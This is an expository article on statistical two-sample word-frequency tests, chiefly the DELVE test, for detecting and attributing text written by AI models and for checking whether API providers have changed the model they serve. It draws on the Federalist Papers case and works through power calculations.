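# Two-sample word-frequency tests for identifying which AI model wrote a text

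## Texts as word counts, and the question a two-sample test asks

A two-sample word-frequency test compares how often each word occurs in two groups of texts and measures whether the counts differ by more than chance would explain. Statisticians developed such tests partly to settle disputes over who wrote an anonymous text. The same tests apply to the output of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because each model uses some words more often than other models or people do. A teacher may suspect that a chatbot wrote a batch of essays, or a company may suspect that its supplier is running a different model from the one it pays for. Both can ask whether two groups of texts could come from the same word frequencies.

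### From a sentence to a vector of counts

The sentence "The cat saw the dog and the dog ran" has nine words, six of them distinct. "The" occurs three times, "dog" twice, and "cat", "saw", "and" and "ran" once each. Listed in a fixed order, these counts form the vector (3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1). With a longer word list, every word that the sentence lacks adds a zero. Researchers call this representation a bag of words because it discards word order. "The dog saw the cat and the dog ran" gives the same vector, although the dog now sees the cat. Kipnis (2022), in *Higher Criticism for Discriminating Word-Frequency Tables and Authorship Attribution*, notes that the entries can also count short phrases or any other countable feature of a text. The number of distinct words or features in the comparison is the vocabulary size, p.

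The multinomial model describes how such a vector could arise. Each source, whether a person or an AI model, has a word-frequency distribution: a probability for every word in the vocabulary. To produce a text of N words, the source draws N times from this distribution, with the same probabilities at each draw and no draw affecting another. If word j has probability ω_j and occurs x_j times, the probability of the whole vector of counts is

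$$P(x_1,\dots,x_p)=\frac{N!}{x_1!\,x_2!\cdots x_p!}\;\omega_1^{x_1}\omega_2^{x_2}\cdots\omega_p^{x_p}.$$

Suppose a source uses "the" 30% of the time, "dog" 20%, and the other four words of the example 10% each, with the last 10% spread over the rest of its vocabulary. Each ordering of the nine words has a probability of 0.3³ × 0.2² × 0.1⁴, about one in nine million. The fraction with the factorials gives the number of possible orderings, here 30,240, so the vector (3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1) has a probability of about 0.0033.

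The model treats a text as words drawn independently at random, which is not how people write. It makes "the the the dog dog cat saw and ran" exactly as likely as "the dog saw the cat and the dog ran." In real writing, words also depend on one another, so an essay that mentions a dog once will probably mention it again. The model is still useful because it estimates how much word counts vary by chance. A word with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 should appear about 10 times in 10,000 words, give or take 3. If two texts of that length contain it 9 and 12 times, chance could easily explain the difference, but it would be an unlikely explanation for 9 and 40. Kipnis does not assume that the model is strictly true, and treats the test's result as a measure of how far apart two texts are.

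### The equality hypothesis and the two ways to be wrong

Most comparisons involve groups of texts, and the texts in a group may differ in length and subject. Cai, Ke and Turner (2023), in *Testing High-dimensional Multinomials with Applications to Text Analysis*, therefore give every text i its own length N_i and its own word-frequency distribution Ω_i. They define the average for a group by weighting each text by its length:

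$$\mu=\frac{\sum_i N_i\,\Omega_i}{\sum_i N_i}.$$

If a group contains a 1,000-word text that uses "upon" 2 times per thousand words and a 3,000-word text that uses it 6 times per thousand, the group's average is 5 per thousand, because longer texts count for more. Under the equality hypothesis, the two groups have the same average, μ₁ = μ₂, for every word in the vocabulary. Texts within a group can still differ. For example, a group with one essay on cats and one on dogs can match a group in which every essay covers both. The hypothesis is about the underlying word frequencies rather than the observed counts, which are almost never identical even in two batches from the same source.

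A test reduces the two groups to one number, the test statistic, which tends to grow as the counts move apart. Cai and colleagues call their statistic DELVE. The tester rejects the equality hypothesis when the statistic passes a threshold. A false positive is a rejection when the hypothesis is true, and a false negative is a failure to reject when it is false. For example, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, monitored commercial AI services for unannounced changes. There, a false positive is an alarm when nothing has changed, and a false negative is a change the monitor misses.

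The tester sets the false-positive rate in advance, often at 5%, by choosing the threshold. False alarms add up when the test is repeated. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 services once a day for 23 days. A 5% test run on that schedule would raise about 61 false alarms even if no provider had changed anything. The team counted a change only when a service's behavior had been stable for at least four days and then stayed different for at least four more.

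A p-value is the probability, if the equality hypothesis is true, of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one. To estimate it without a formula, one can pool all the texts, deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recompute the statistic, and repeat this 1,000 times. If 12 of the 1,000 shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.012. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) offers this shuffling as one of two ways to get p-values when comparing AI models. A p-value of 0.012 does not mean that the two groups have a 1.2% chance of sharing a source, because that chance also depends on how plausible a shared source was before the test.

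Power is the probability that a test rejects the equality hypothesis when it is false. It rises with the amount of text and the size of the difference. Gao and colleagues measured it by altering AI models in known ways, such as storing their parameters less precisely, and recording how often their test detected the change. With an average of 10 outputs per prompt, the median power was 77.4%, so in a typical case the test missed the alteration more than a fifth of the time. Their test compares outputs position by position instead of counting words, but power means the same thing for both kinds of test. When power is low, a failure to reject is weak evidence that two sources are the same.

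### Three tasks, and the two groups in each

People who ask "did an AI write this?" may have different problems in mind, and each problem needs a different pair of groups.

Detection means deciding whether a person or a machine wrote texts of unknown source. The test compares these questioned texts with human writing of the same kind. A rejection shows only that the questioned texts differ from that particular human writing, which could also happen if they were written by people with different habits. A careful tester therefore also compares the questioned texts with machine output.

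Attribution means finding which of several models wrote the questioned texts. Each candidate requires a comparison between those texts and a reference corpus, a collection of texts known to come from that candidate. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that detecting that a model wrote a harmful text is often not enough, because an investigator may need to trace the model or its provider. To build reference texts, they wrote prompts from details of existing human texts, such as the headline of a news article, and gave the same prompts to five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama).

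The remaining task is to check whether two batches of text come from the same model, without having to identify that model. One batch comes from a trusted copy of the model, or from the same service at an earlier date, and the other comes from the service as it runs today. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve a model to customers. All of them offered versions of Meta's Llama, whose parameters are public. The outputs of 11 endpoints differed detectably from those of Meta's own release.

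Text that a person and a model wrote together fits none of these pairings well, because it can differ from both the human and the machine reference. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (2024), a survey of the field, treats such text as a separate problem.

### The Federalist Papers

The classic case of attribution by word counts concerns *The Federalist*, 77 newspaper essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under one pseudonym in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Historians generally agree that Jay wrote five, Hamilton 43 and Madison 14. Hamilton and Madison wrote three more together, in uncertain proportions. The remaining 12 were in dispute between the two men, and *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963) used them to compare statistical methods.

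Hamilton and Madison were hard to tell apart. Both wrote in the ornate style of the period, and in the undisputed essays Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59. But the historian Douglass Adair had noticed that "while" and "whilst" separated them quite well, and Mosteller and Wallace looked for more words of that kind.

Mosteller and Wallace worried mainly about words whose rates depend on subject matter, which they called contextual. The rate of "war" varied widely within both Hamilton's and Madison's work because some essays dealt with armies and others with voting, so a difference in its rate might reflect the topic rather than the author. Articles, prepositions and conjunctions are much steadier. Hamilton used "upon" about 3 times per thousand words and Madison about once in 6,000, on almost any subject. Mosteller and Wallace gathered a pool of 165 words, partly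 from a general list of function words and partly from an index of the two men's writings, from which they had removed words that seemed to depend on the topic. They then cut the pool to 30.

For each word, Mosteller and Wallace calculated the ratio of the probabilities of its count under the two authors' usual rates. In their teaching example, Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times. The probability that a 2,000-word essay contains it four times is then 0.0016 under Hamilton's rate and 0.015 under Madison's, a ratio of about 10 to 1 for Madison. They multiplied these ratios across all 30 words and used Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating odds on new evidence, to combine the product with a reader's initial odds. The results favored Madison for all 12 essays. Even after several downward corrections, the odds for the weakest case, No. 55, were 80 to 1. Common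 words such as "by", "to" and "of" contributed more to the result than rare, distinctive words such as "whilst".

The direction of these results was more certain than their size. Mosteller and Wallace ran the analysis once with a fixed rate for each author and word, and once with rates that vary from essay to essay. For one essay by Hamilton, this choice changed the odds by a factor of about 22,000. They also found that words chosen because they work well on one set of texts work less well on another. In a simpler parallel analysis, 20 chosen words separated the two authors by 6.9 standard deviations on the essays used to choose them, and by 4.5 on essays held back for checking.

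TIME's 1962 report on the work ended with the objection that Hamilton might have written the essays and Madison might have crossed out every "upon" when he edited them later. Mosteller and Wallace thought this unlikely because Madison would have had to revise enormously to bring all the word rates into line with his own. They did concede that odds of even thousands to one were a little extreme, given events outside the model such as mistakes in calculation.

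Their method always picked whichever of Hamilton and Madison fitted better, even if neither had written the essay. That did little harm here, because the historical record had supplied a closed set, meaning that the true author was certainly among the candidates. Cai and colleagues restate the problem as a two-sample test between the disputed text and the corpus of one known author, so testing each candidate separately can reject both.

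### How an AI model differs from Madison

Mosteller and Wallace had about 94,000 words known to be Hamilton's and 114,000 known to be Madison's, which they called "surprisingly little for most purposes". A word that Hamilton used once in 4,000 words would occur about 23 times in his corpus, give or take 5 by chance. His corpus cannot be enlarged, but anyone with access to an AI model can have it generate ten million words, in which a word of the same frequency would occur about 2,500 times, give or take 50. This reduces the uncertainty from about a fifth of the count to about a fiftieth, although the questioned texts remain scarce.

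A tester can also choose what the model writes about. If the questioned texts are product reviews, the reference corpus can consist of reviews of the same products, as in the matched prompts of Ko and colleagues. This removes much of the danger that led Mosteller and Wallace to discard words like "war", but not all of it, because the tester seldom knows the exact instructions behind the questioned texts. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that a system prompt, the standing instructions a provider places before each conversation, can by itself make a text-based test conclude that an honest provider has swapped the model.

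The other difference makes the tester's job harder. Madison's essays do not change, but a provider can alter the service behind a model's name at any time. Chauvin and colleagues report that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Of the 53 endpoints they monitored, 8 changed lastingly within 23 days. In one of these cases, the public changelog of the provider, Together AI, confirms that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that a provider can also switch models for only a fraction of requests, so that a single batch of text contains the work of two models.

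Ordinary model upgrades can also make attribution less accurate. Ko and colleagues trained an attribution system on the oldest of four versions in each model family. It named the right family for 99.7% of new texts from those versions and 84.3% of texts from the three later ones. Their system uses a language model's probabilities instead of word counts, but a word-count test has the same problem because its reference corpus describes a model as it was when it was sampled. If the questioned texts are a year old and the provider has since withdrawn the version used at the time, the tester can no longer collect a matching sample.

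## How the DELVE test compares two groups of texts

DELVE measures the distance between the average word frequencies of two groups of texts, subtracts the distance expected by chance, and divides the remainder by its estimated standard deviation. This gives a z-score, which a tester converts into a p-value with the normal curve. Cai and colleagues took the name from "DEbiased and Length-adjusted Variability Estimator", and it is unrelated to the word "delve", which many readers treat as a mark of AI prose. The test works for any number of groups, up to one per text, but authorship questions need only two, so the formulas here are for two.

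### The distance between the averages

Suppose the first group has n texts. Text i has N_i words and contains word j X_ij times. Together the texts have N words, of which X_j are word j. For the second group, the corresponding symbols are m, M_i, G_ij, M and G_j. The estimated average frequencies of word j are

$$\hat\mu_{1j}=\frac{X_j}{N},\qquad \hat\mu_{2j}=\frac{G_j}{M}.$$

The hats mark estimates from observed counts, as opposed to the true averages μ₁ and μ₂ in the equality hypothesis. Pooling the counts gives longer texts more weight, which matches the definition of those averages. The raw distance between the groups is the sum of the squared differences over all p words:

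$$\sum_{j=1}^{p}(\hat\mu_{1j}-\hat\mu_{2j})^2.$$

For example, two ten-word texts might use the same four words. The first text uses them 4, 3, 2 and 1 times, and the second uses them 1, 2, 3 and 4 times. The frequencies differ by 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the raw distance is 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.20.

Squaring the frequency differences without weighting them gives common words most of the influence. If one group uses "the" for 6% of its words and the other for 5%, that word adds 0.0001 to the distance. A word that doubles from 1 to 2 occurrences per 10,000 words adds only 0.00000001. Cai and colleagues describe a version that divides each word's contribution by its estimated frequency, or by 1/p if that is larger. This version needs far more words of text than there are words in the vocabulary, because otherwise the estimated frequencies are too rough to use as weights.

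### Why chance inflates the distance

The raw distance is almost never zero, even when both groups come from one source. An example, also used in later sections, illustrates the size of this problem. It has a vocabulary of 10,000 words that are equally common on average across two models, a simplification since real word frequencies vary widely. Model A uses half of the words 10% more often than average and the other half 10% less often, and model B does the reverse. Each word's frequency is therefore 0.00011 under one model and 0.00009 under the other. The difference is 0.00002, and its square is 0.0000000004. Summed over all 10,000 words, the true squared distance is 0.000004.

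In samples of 1,000 words from each model, a given word has an expected count of only 0.1 per sample, so most of the vocabulary does not appear. Each sample contains roughly 950 different words, and only about 90 appear in both. Nearly every word that appears therefore occurs once in one sample and never in the other, which adds (1/1,000)², or 0.000001, to the raw distance. With nearly 2,000 such words, the raw distance is about 0.002. That is 500 times the true squared distance, and two samples from model A alone would give almost the same figure.

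The expected noise for a single text of N words is slightly below 1/N, so comparing texts of N and M words adds about 1/N + 1/M, or 0.002 when both have 1,000 words. A tester who ignores this can name the wrong model. Suppose model A wrote a questioned text of 1,000 words, and the tester has a reference corpus of 1,000 words from A and one of 100,000 words from B. The expected raw distance is about 0.002 to A but 0.001 to B, only because B's corpus is larger.

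DELVE removes this bias by estimating it from the counts. Under the multinomial model, the count of word j in text i has a variance of N_i Ω_ij(1 − Ω_ij), where Ω_ij is the word's true frequency in that text. The quantity X_ij(N_i − X_ij)/(N_i − 1) equals that variance on average. The divisor is N_i − 1 for the same reason that the usual formula for a sample variance divides by one less than the sample size. Subtracting these estimates for every word and text, and multiplying by a factor for the amount of text, gives the numerator of the test:

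$$T=\frac{NM}{N+M}\left[\sum_{j}(\hat\mu_{1j}-\hat\mu_{2j})^2-\sum_{i,j}\frac{X_{ij}(N_i-X_{ij})}{N^2(N_i-1)}-\sum_{i,j}\frac{G_{ij}(M_i-G_{ij})}{M^2(M_i-1)}\right].$$

On average, the bracket equals the true squared distance between μ₁ and μ₂, whatever the lengths of the texts. In the toy case, the products X(N − X) for the first text are 4×6, 3×7, 2×8 and 1×9, which sum to 70. Dividing by 10² × 9 = 900 gives 0.078. The second text also gives 0.078, so the expected noise is 0.156 and the bracket is 0.20 − 0.156 = 0.044. The factor NM/(N + M) is 100/20 = 5, so T is about 0.22.

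When each group is a single text, the bracket equals the share of word pairs within the first text that are the same word, plus the same share for the second text, minus twice the share of matching pairs when one word comes from each text. If two sources have different habits, two words from the same source match more often than two words from different sources. In the toy case, 20 of the 90 ordered pairs within each text match, and so do 20 of the 100 pairs across the texts, which gives 0.222 + 0.222 − 0.400 = 0.044 again. A word that occurs only once in all the data forms no matching pairs, so it contributes nothing.

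Counting matching pairs also shows why 1,000 words per sample give little evidence in the running example. Two random words from model A match with a probability of 1.01 in 10,000, and a word from A matches a word from B with a probability of 0.99 in 10,000. If A and B were identical, both probabilities would be 1 in 10,000. A tester would therefore expect about 50.4 matching pairs within each sample instead of 50, and 99 across the samples instead of 100. Chance shifts these counts by about 7 and 10, much more than the differences the tester is trying to detect. The correction removes the average effect of this noise on the distance, but not the random variation.

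### From T to a z-score

To judge whether T is large, the tester needs the size of that scatter. If the two groups have the same word frequencies μ_j, the variance of T is close to 2Σμ_j², which is twice the probability that two random words match. DELVE estimates it by counting matching pairs, both across the groups and within them. Write

$$R_j=\sum_i\left(\frac{N_i}{N_i-1}\right)^2X_{ij}(X_{ij}-1)+\sum_{i\neq i'}X_{ij}X_{i'j}$$

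for the matching pairs of word j inside the first group. The first sum counts pairs within one text, with a small adjustment for its length, and the other counts pairs from two different texts. S_j is the same quantity for the second group, with G and M in place of X and N. The variance estimate and the test statistic are then

$$V=\frac{2}{(N+M)^2}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\left[2X_jG_j+\frac{M^2}{N^2}R_j+\frac{N^2}{M^2}S_j\right],\qquad \psi=\frac{T}{\sqrt V}.$$

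In the toy case, the pairs across the texts contribute 0.200 to V and the pairs within the texts contribute 0.123 per text, for a total of 0.447. The square root is 0.669, so the z-score ψ is 0.22/0.669, or about 0.33. About 37% of the area under the normal curve lies above that point, so p is about 0.37.

The test rejects the equality hypothesis only when ψ is large and positive, above 1.645 at the 5% level, because a real difference can only raise the average of T. T can be negative. If both toy texts had the counts 4, 3, 2 and 1, the raw distance would be zero, T would be −0.78 and p would be about 0.85, because the texts would be more alike than two random samples from one source usually are. In the running example with 1,000 words per side, T averages 500 × 0.000004 = 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.014. The average z-score is therefore about 0.14, and the test would nearly always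 miss the difference between the two models.

Anyone who programs the test from the paper should check the variance formula. The main text of both the preprint and the accepted manuscript by Cai and colleagues prints the pairs within one text as X_ij(X_ij − 1)/(N_i(N_i − 1)). This leaves out a factor of N_i³/(N_i − 1) that the paper's own expression for the true variance contains. The proofs in the supplement include the factor, as does Ke (2023), in *Text analysis and testing of high-dimensional multinomials*, a set of slides from a talk. (The slides have a different slip: they double the term for pairs across groups.)

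The missing factor matters most in attribution. In the toy case, the formula as printed gives a z-score of 0.49 and a p-value of 0.31. For two long texts of equal length, it halves the variance estimate, so a 5% test would raise false alarms about 12% of the time. For one questioned text compared with a reference corpus ten times as long, the rate would be about 25%. When each group consists of many short texts, the error is negligible. The omission looks like a misprint. In one of the paper's simulations, every text was its own group, and the printed formula would have inflated the z-scores about sixfold, but they followed the normal curve.

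### Pearson's chi-square and the likelihood ratio

Pearson's chi-square test and the likelihood-ratio test are older ways to answer the same question. Pearson's test takes the difference between each count and the count expected if both groups shared one set of frequencies, squares it, divides by the expected count, and sums the results over all words. For two groups of equal size, this reduces to Σ(X_j − G_j)²/(X_j + G_j). In the toy case this is 9/5 + 1/5 + 1/5 + 9/5 = 4.0. With four words there are three degrees of freedom, so the p-value is about 0.26. The likelihood-ratio test compares the probability of the counts when each group has its own frequencies with their probability when the groups share one set. It gives a statistic of 4.26 and a p-value of about 0.23.

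None of the three tests finds a difference between the toy texts, and the gap between 0.26 and 0.37 doesn't show which test is better. DELVE's theory relies on many words each adding a little to T, so four words are too few, and the example only illustrates the arithmetic. For short word lists, Cai and colleagues propose a variant, exact DELVE, whose variance estimate keeps terms that V drops because they become negligible in a large vocabulary.

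Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2018), in *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials*, note that both older tests can have poor power when the vocabulary is large. Kipnis adds that they are also not optimal when word frequencies are very unequal, and that word counts from natural text typically have a large vocabulary relative to the amount of text.

The running example shows how this happens to Pearson's test. Two samples of 1,000 words contain about 1,800 different words between them, and about 1,640 of those occur only once. A word that occurs once adds exactly 1 to the statistic whichever sample it is in, so it carries no information about the difference. The textbook approximation still treats each word as a source of variation, so it implies a standard deviation of about 60, when the actual one is about 13. This puts the 5% cutoff about 100 above the statistic's average, which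 neither chance nor the small difference between A and B would ever reach. The chi-square table is therefore useless here, though a tester could find a proper cutoff by shuffling the data.

### What the theorem requires and what it offers

The normal curve is an approximation, and Cai and colleagues proved when it holds. Their theorem for two groups covers texts whose word counts are independent of one another and follow the multinomial model. Every text must have at least two words, and no single word may make up almost all of a text. The smaller group needs many more words than the square root of the vocabulary size. That square root is 100 in the running example, so 1,000 words is enough for a valid p-value, though far too few for good power. Neither the average word frequencies nor those of individual texts may be too concentrated in a handful of words.

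Ordinary prose fits the last condition poorly. The ratio Σμ_j⁴/(Σμ_j²)² measures the dependence on common words, and the theorem requires it to be close to zero. It is 0.0001 in the running example and 0.25 in the toy case. Under Zipf's law, a rule of thumb by which the tenth most common word is a tenth as frequent as the most common one, the ratio is about 0.4 however large the vocabulary is. The true distribution of ψ then has a longer right tail than the normal curve, so very small p-values overstate the evidence. Ke lists these unbalanced frequencies among the main difficulties of the problem. Cai and colleagues removed common words such as "the" and "for" before analyzing real texts. This brings the data closer to the theory, but authorship studies since Mosteller and Wallace have relied on such words.

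The theorem allows the texts in a group to have different word frequencies, as long as the two group averages agree. This matters because a reference corpus usually covers many subjects. The groups can also differ greatly in size, so one questioned text can be compared with a corpus of a million words. The tester does not need to know the true word frequencies, because ψ follows the same normal curve whatever they are.

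The DELVE test does not require shuffling texts between the groups, as Gao and colleagues did in one version of their test. According to Cai and colleagues, earlier two-sample statistics of this kind had no usable formula for the p-value, so testers had to shuffle the data or accept an overly cautious cutoff. Shuffling takes computing time, and with few texts it cannot give a small p-value. For example, one questioned text and 19 reference texts allow only 20 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05.

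DELVE uses only the averages and variances of the multinomial model, and Cai and colleagues argue that this makes it fairly robust when the model is wrong. But the variance is the part most likely to be wrong in real writing, because a word that has occurred once tends to occur again. The counts then vary more than the correction assumes, so some of the noise stays in T.

*Change-point analysis of textual data* (2026) studies a related problem, finding when word frequencies change in a stream of documents, and uses a different statistic. In simulated documents whose words depended on one another, the false positive rate exceeded the chosen level under every method of computing p-values except the nonparametric bootstrap, which resamples the observed data instead of simulating from a fitted model. The researchers suspect that their statistic overestimates how much information dependent words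 carry. They recommend the nonparametric bootstrap, and fewer keywords, whenever there is reason to doubt the multinomial model. DELVE users can check their p-values for the same problem by running the test on pairs of groups known to come from one source.

### DELVE+

On some real datasets, Cai and colleagues found that V was very small, which made the p-values of the original test implausibly tiny. They therefore introduced DELVE+, which enlarges the variance estimate as the z-score grows:

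$$\psi^+=\frac{T}{\sqrt{V^+}},\qquad V^+=V\left(1+\|\hat\mu\|\,\psi\right),\qquad \|\hat\mu\|=\sqrt{\sum_j\hat\mu_j^2}.$$

Here μ̂_j is the frequency of word j in both groups combined. The formula amounts to dividing ψ by the square root of 1 + ‖μ̂‖ψ. The quantity ‖μ̂‖ is small when the text spreads over many words and larger when a few words dominate. At ‖μ̂‖ = 0.1, a z-score of 2 shrinks to 1.8, one of 20 to 11.5, and one of 100 to 30. At that same value of ‖μ̂‖, ψ has to reach about 1.79 instead of 1.645 to pass the 5% threshold, so DELVE+ seldom changes the result of a 5% test and mainly shrinks extreme values. In the toy case, ‖μ̂‖ is 0.5 and the z-score falls from 0.33 to 0.31.

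Cai and colleagues proved that if ‖μ̂‖ tends to zero, DELVE and DELVE+ both follow the normal curve in the limit under the equality hypothesis, and DELVE+ grows without bound wherever DELVE does. They used DELVE+ for all their analyses of real text. The adjustment is a practical safeguard that is not derived from a model of how real counts vary, so a p-value from DELVE+ can still be too small.

### How the test did in simulations

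Cai and colleagues first checked whether the statistic follows the normal curve. They simulated 2,000 datasets in which all texts shared one set of word frequencies (the null case) and 2,000 in which each text had its own random set. Each dataset had 50 texts of 10 to 20 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 100 words and divided into five groups. In the null case, the values of DELVE and DELVE+ fitted the normal curve reasonably well, and the values from differing texts were separate from them. The fit was slightly worse with 300 words and 50 groups. When the texts differed, DELVE+ gave smaller z-scores than DELVE, as its formula implies.

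The power experiments used a design much like the running example. Each group had the frequencies of some words raised by a fixed proportion and those of an equal number of others lowered. The test was run on 500 datasets at each of ten sizes of difference. With no difference between the groups, the 5% test rejected the null hypothesis at most 5% of the time, and the rejection rate rose to 100% as the difference grew.

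Cai and colleagues used the same design to compare DELVE+ with the older likelihood-ratio test, and it favored the likelihood-ratio test in two ways. All texts in a group shared one set of frequencies, the only case in which that test is defined. They also gave it an ideal cutoff from 500 simulated null datasets, because no formula for the cutoff is known. DELVE+ still had clearly higher power when the tests covered 200 words. When they covered 10 words, the two had similar power, and the likelihood-ratio test was slightly ahead. A tester who compares a short list of function words therefore loses little by using the likelihood-ratio test, provided that the texts in each group are alike.

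The comparison with the uncorrected distance is harder to interpret. Cai and colleagues report that, with five groups and 100 words, DELVE+ distinguished the null datasets from the others and the uncorrected statistic did not. Yet their formulas put the average of the uncorrected statistic near 4.0 in the null case and near 5.8 in the other, with a chance spread of about 0.3 around the null value, so the two distributions should hardly overlap. The supplement also contains an example in which the uncorrected statistic is smaller on average when the groups differ, but the example understates the true distance by a factor equal to the vocabulary size. Correcting this error makes the statistic larger when the groups differ, as expected.

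For two single texts, the correction is nearly the same as subtracting the constant 1/N + 1/M, so it can hardly change which of two equally long texts looks closer to a third. The correction is still useful because it centers the statistic on zero, so that one cutoff works for every comparison, and because it lets the tester compare candidates whose reference corpora differ in size.

All the settings that Cai and colleagues describe in full use very short texts, small vocabularies and at least five groups. They are a fair check of the general formula, but comparing a long questioned text with a large corpus from one model is a different case. In that case, the within-text part, which is wrong in the printed formula, makes up most of V.

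## How vocabulary size, text length and group sizes set the power

With 1,000 words from each model, DELVE nearly always fails to detect the 10% differences in the running example. The amount of text it would need depends on the size of the differences, how evenly the text is spread across the vocabulary, and the sizes of both groups. One formula for the expected z-score combines these factors.

### The expected z-score

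On average, T equals the true squared distance times NM/(N + M). Its standard deviation is about √2 times ‖μ‖, the length of the average frequency vector, if the two groups have nearly the same frequencies. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives

$$\mathrm{E}(\psi)\approx\frac{NM}{N+M}\cdot\frac{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2}{\sqrt2\,\|\mu\|},\qquad \|\mu\|=\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}.$$

In the running example, the squared distance is 0.000004, and ‖μ‖ is the square root of 10,000 × 0.0001², which is 0.01. With 10,000 words per side, T averages 5,000 × 0.000004 = 0.02 and has a standard deviation of 0.0141, so the expected z-score is 1.41. The z-scores follow a bell curve centered on that value with a standard deviation of about 1. The power of a 5% test is the share of that curve above 1.645, or about 41%. With 1,000 words per side, the expected z-score is 0.14 and the power is 7%, barely above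 the 5% rejection rate that chance alone would produce.

To reach 80% power, the expected z-score has to be 1.645 + 0.84, or about 2.49. That takes about 17,600 words per side, the equivalent of 35 essays of 500 words from each model. A tester who runs many comparisons and sets the false-positive rate at 0.1% needs about 27,800. (A real difference also adds a little scatter to T, which these figures ignore. At 10,000 words per side it raises the standard deviation by about 2%.)

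The size of the differences matters most, because the formula squares the differences. If the two models differed from the average by 5% instead of 10%, the test would need four times as much text, about 70,000 words per side. At 20%, it would need about 4,400. Under the multinomial model, the number of texts hardly matters, so one text of 10,000 words and 20 texts of 500 words give the same expected z-score.

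A larger vocabulary lowers the power because the test's only evidence is matching pairs of words, which become rarer as the vocabulary grows. If every word's frequency still differs by 10% but the text is spread over more words, the squared distance falls as 1/p and ‖μ‖ falls only as 1/√p, so the expected z-score falls as 1/√p. With 10,000 words per side, the expected z-score is 4.5 for a vocabulary of 1,000 words (power above 99%), 1.4 for 10,000 words (41%) and 0.45 for 100,000 words (12%).

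Because the z-score grows with the amount of text, it does not measure how different two sources are. Cai and colleagues computed a DELVE+ score for the variety within each statistician's abstracts, treating every abstract as its own group. Statisticians with more papers had higher scores, and the most prolific, with 82 papers, scored above 20. Cai and colleagues concluded that senior authors write more varied abstracts. But in this setting the expected score grows with the square root of the number of papers even if the variety stays the same, so an author with 82 papers would score almost three times as high as an equally varied author with 10. The paper's comparison of heavily reviewed films with statisticians has the same weakness. To compare distances, a tester should use the corrected squared distance divided by ‖μ̂‖², and use the z-score only to judge whether that distance could be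 zero.

### The limit for any test

Cai and colleagues proved that this limit applies to every test, not just DELVE. DELVE's error rates go to zero as the expected z-score grows without bound. When the expected z-score shrinks to zero, every possible test has some sources on which its false-positive and false-negative rates add up to nearly 1, about the same as rejecting at random without reading the texts. The proof covers groups of comparable size. For two single texts of any length, the requirement for DELVE to succeed also matches the best achievable one when the tester measures differences by squared distance.

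The lower bound applies to a tester who does not know which words to watch. In the running example, suppose someone told the tester which 5,000 words model A favors. In a 1,000-word text, A would use those words about 550 times and B about 450 times, with a standard deviation of 16. With a cutoff at 500, the tester would pick the right model more than 99.9% of the time, while DELVE has almost no power on the same text. For a tester without this list of words, an excess of any single word could point to either model, so only the total amount of mismatch is informative.

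A tester who can generate millions of words from both A and B can learn most or all of the list, so the lower bound does not rule out attribution from short texts when the candidates are known and available. The bound applies to the more modest question of whether two groups differ at all, when there is no other source to compare them with.

### Why a huge reference corpus helps only so much

The factor NM/(N + M) is always smaller than the smaller group. If both groups have 10,000 words, it is 5,000. The factor approaches 10,000 as the reference corpus grows and the questioned group stays at 10,000 words. Adding reference text can therefore at most double the expected z-score compared with two equal groups.

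| Reference words, for 10,000 questioned words | Expected z-score | Power of a 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.41 | 41% |
| 20,000 | 1.89 | 60% |
| 50,000 | 2.36 | 76% |
| 100,000 | 2.57 | 82% |
| unlimited | 2.83 | 88% |

A reference corpus ten times as long as the questioned text gives 91% of the maximum expected z-score for that text. In this example, 10,000 questioned words need about 73,000 reference words for 80% power, and no reference corpus is large enough if the questioned group has fewer than about 8,800 words. A single questioned essay of 1,000 words has an expected z-score of at most 0.28 and power below 9%, however long the reference corpus is.

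### Sample sizes in the worst case

Theoretical computer scientists study the same problem under the name closeness testing. They usually measure the difference between two sources by adding up the absolute differences in frequency over all words. This sum, ε, runs from 0 for identical sources to 2 for sources that share no words, and in the running example it is 10,000 × 0.00002 = 0.2. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, proved that a test that is right at least two times in three needs, from each source, a number of words proportional to

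$$\max\left\{\frac{p^{2/3}}{\varepsilon^{4/3}},\;\frac{p^{1/2}}{\varepsilon^{2}}\right\},$$

and that this number is also enough. For the running example, the two terms are about 3,970 and 2,500. These are not recommended sample sizes, because the theorem leaves out a constant factor. The calculation for DELVE follows the second term, with a factor of about seven for 80% power at the 5% level. Both terms are far below p/ε², or 250,000, the order of magnitude needed to estimate every word's frequency to the same accuracy. Detecting that two sources differ takes much less text than learning how they differ.

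The first term is larger here because the running example is not the hardest case. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) describes harder cases, in which the two sources use common words identically and differ only in their rare words. Most matching pairs then come from the common words, and random variation in those pairs hides the difference in the rare words. *Local minimax rates for closeness testing of discrete distributions* (Lam-Weil, Carpentier and Sriperumbudur, 2019) shows how the difficulty depends on the shape of the frequencies as well as on the vocabulary size. It notes that an even vocabulary is the hardest case when the tester knows one source's frequencies exactly, but not when both sources are unknown.

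For groups of different sizes, Bhattacharya and Valiant (2015), in *Testing Closeness With Unequal Sized Samples*, found the trade-off between the two. If the reference corpus has M words, and M is at least the number required for equal groups, the questioned group needs a number of words proportional to

$$\max\left\{\frac{p}{\sqrt{M}\,\varepsilon^{2}},\;\frac{p^{1/2}}{\varepsilon^{2}}\right\}.$$

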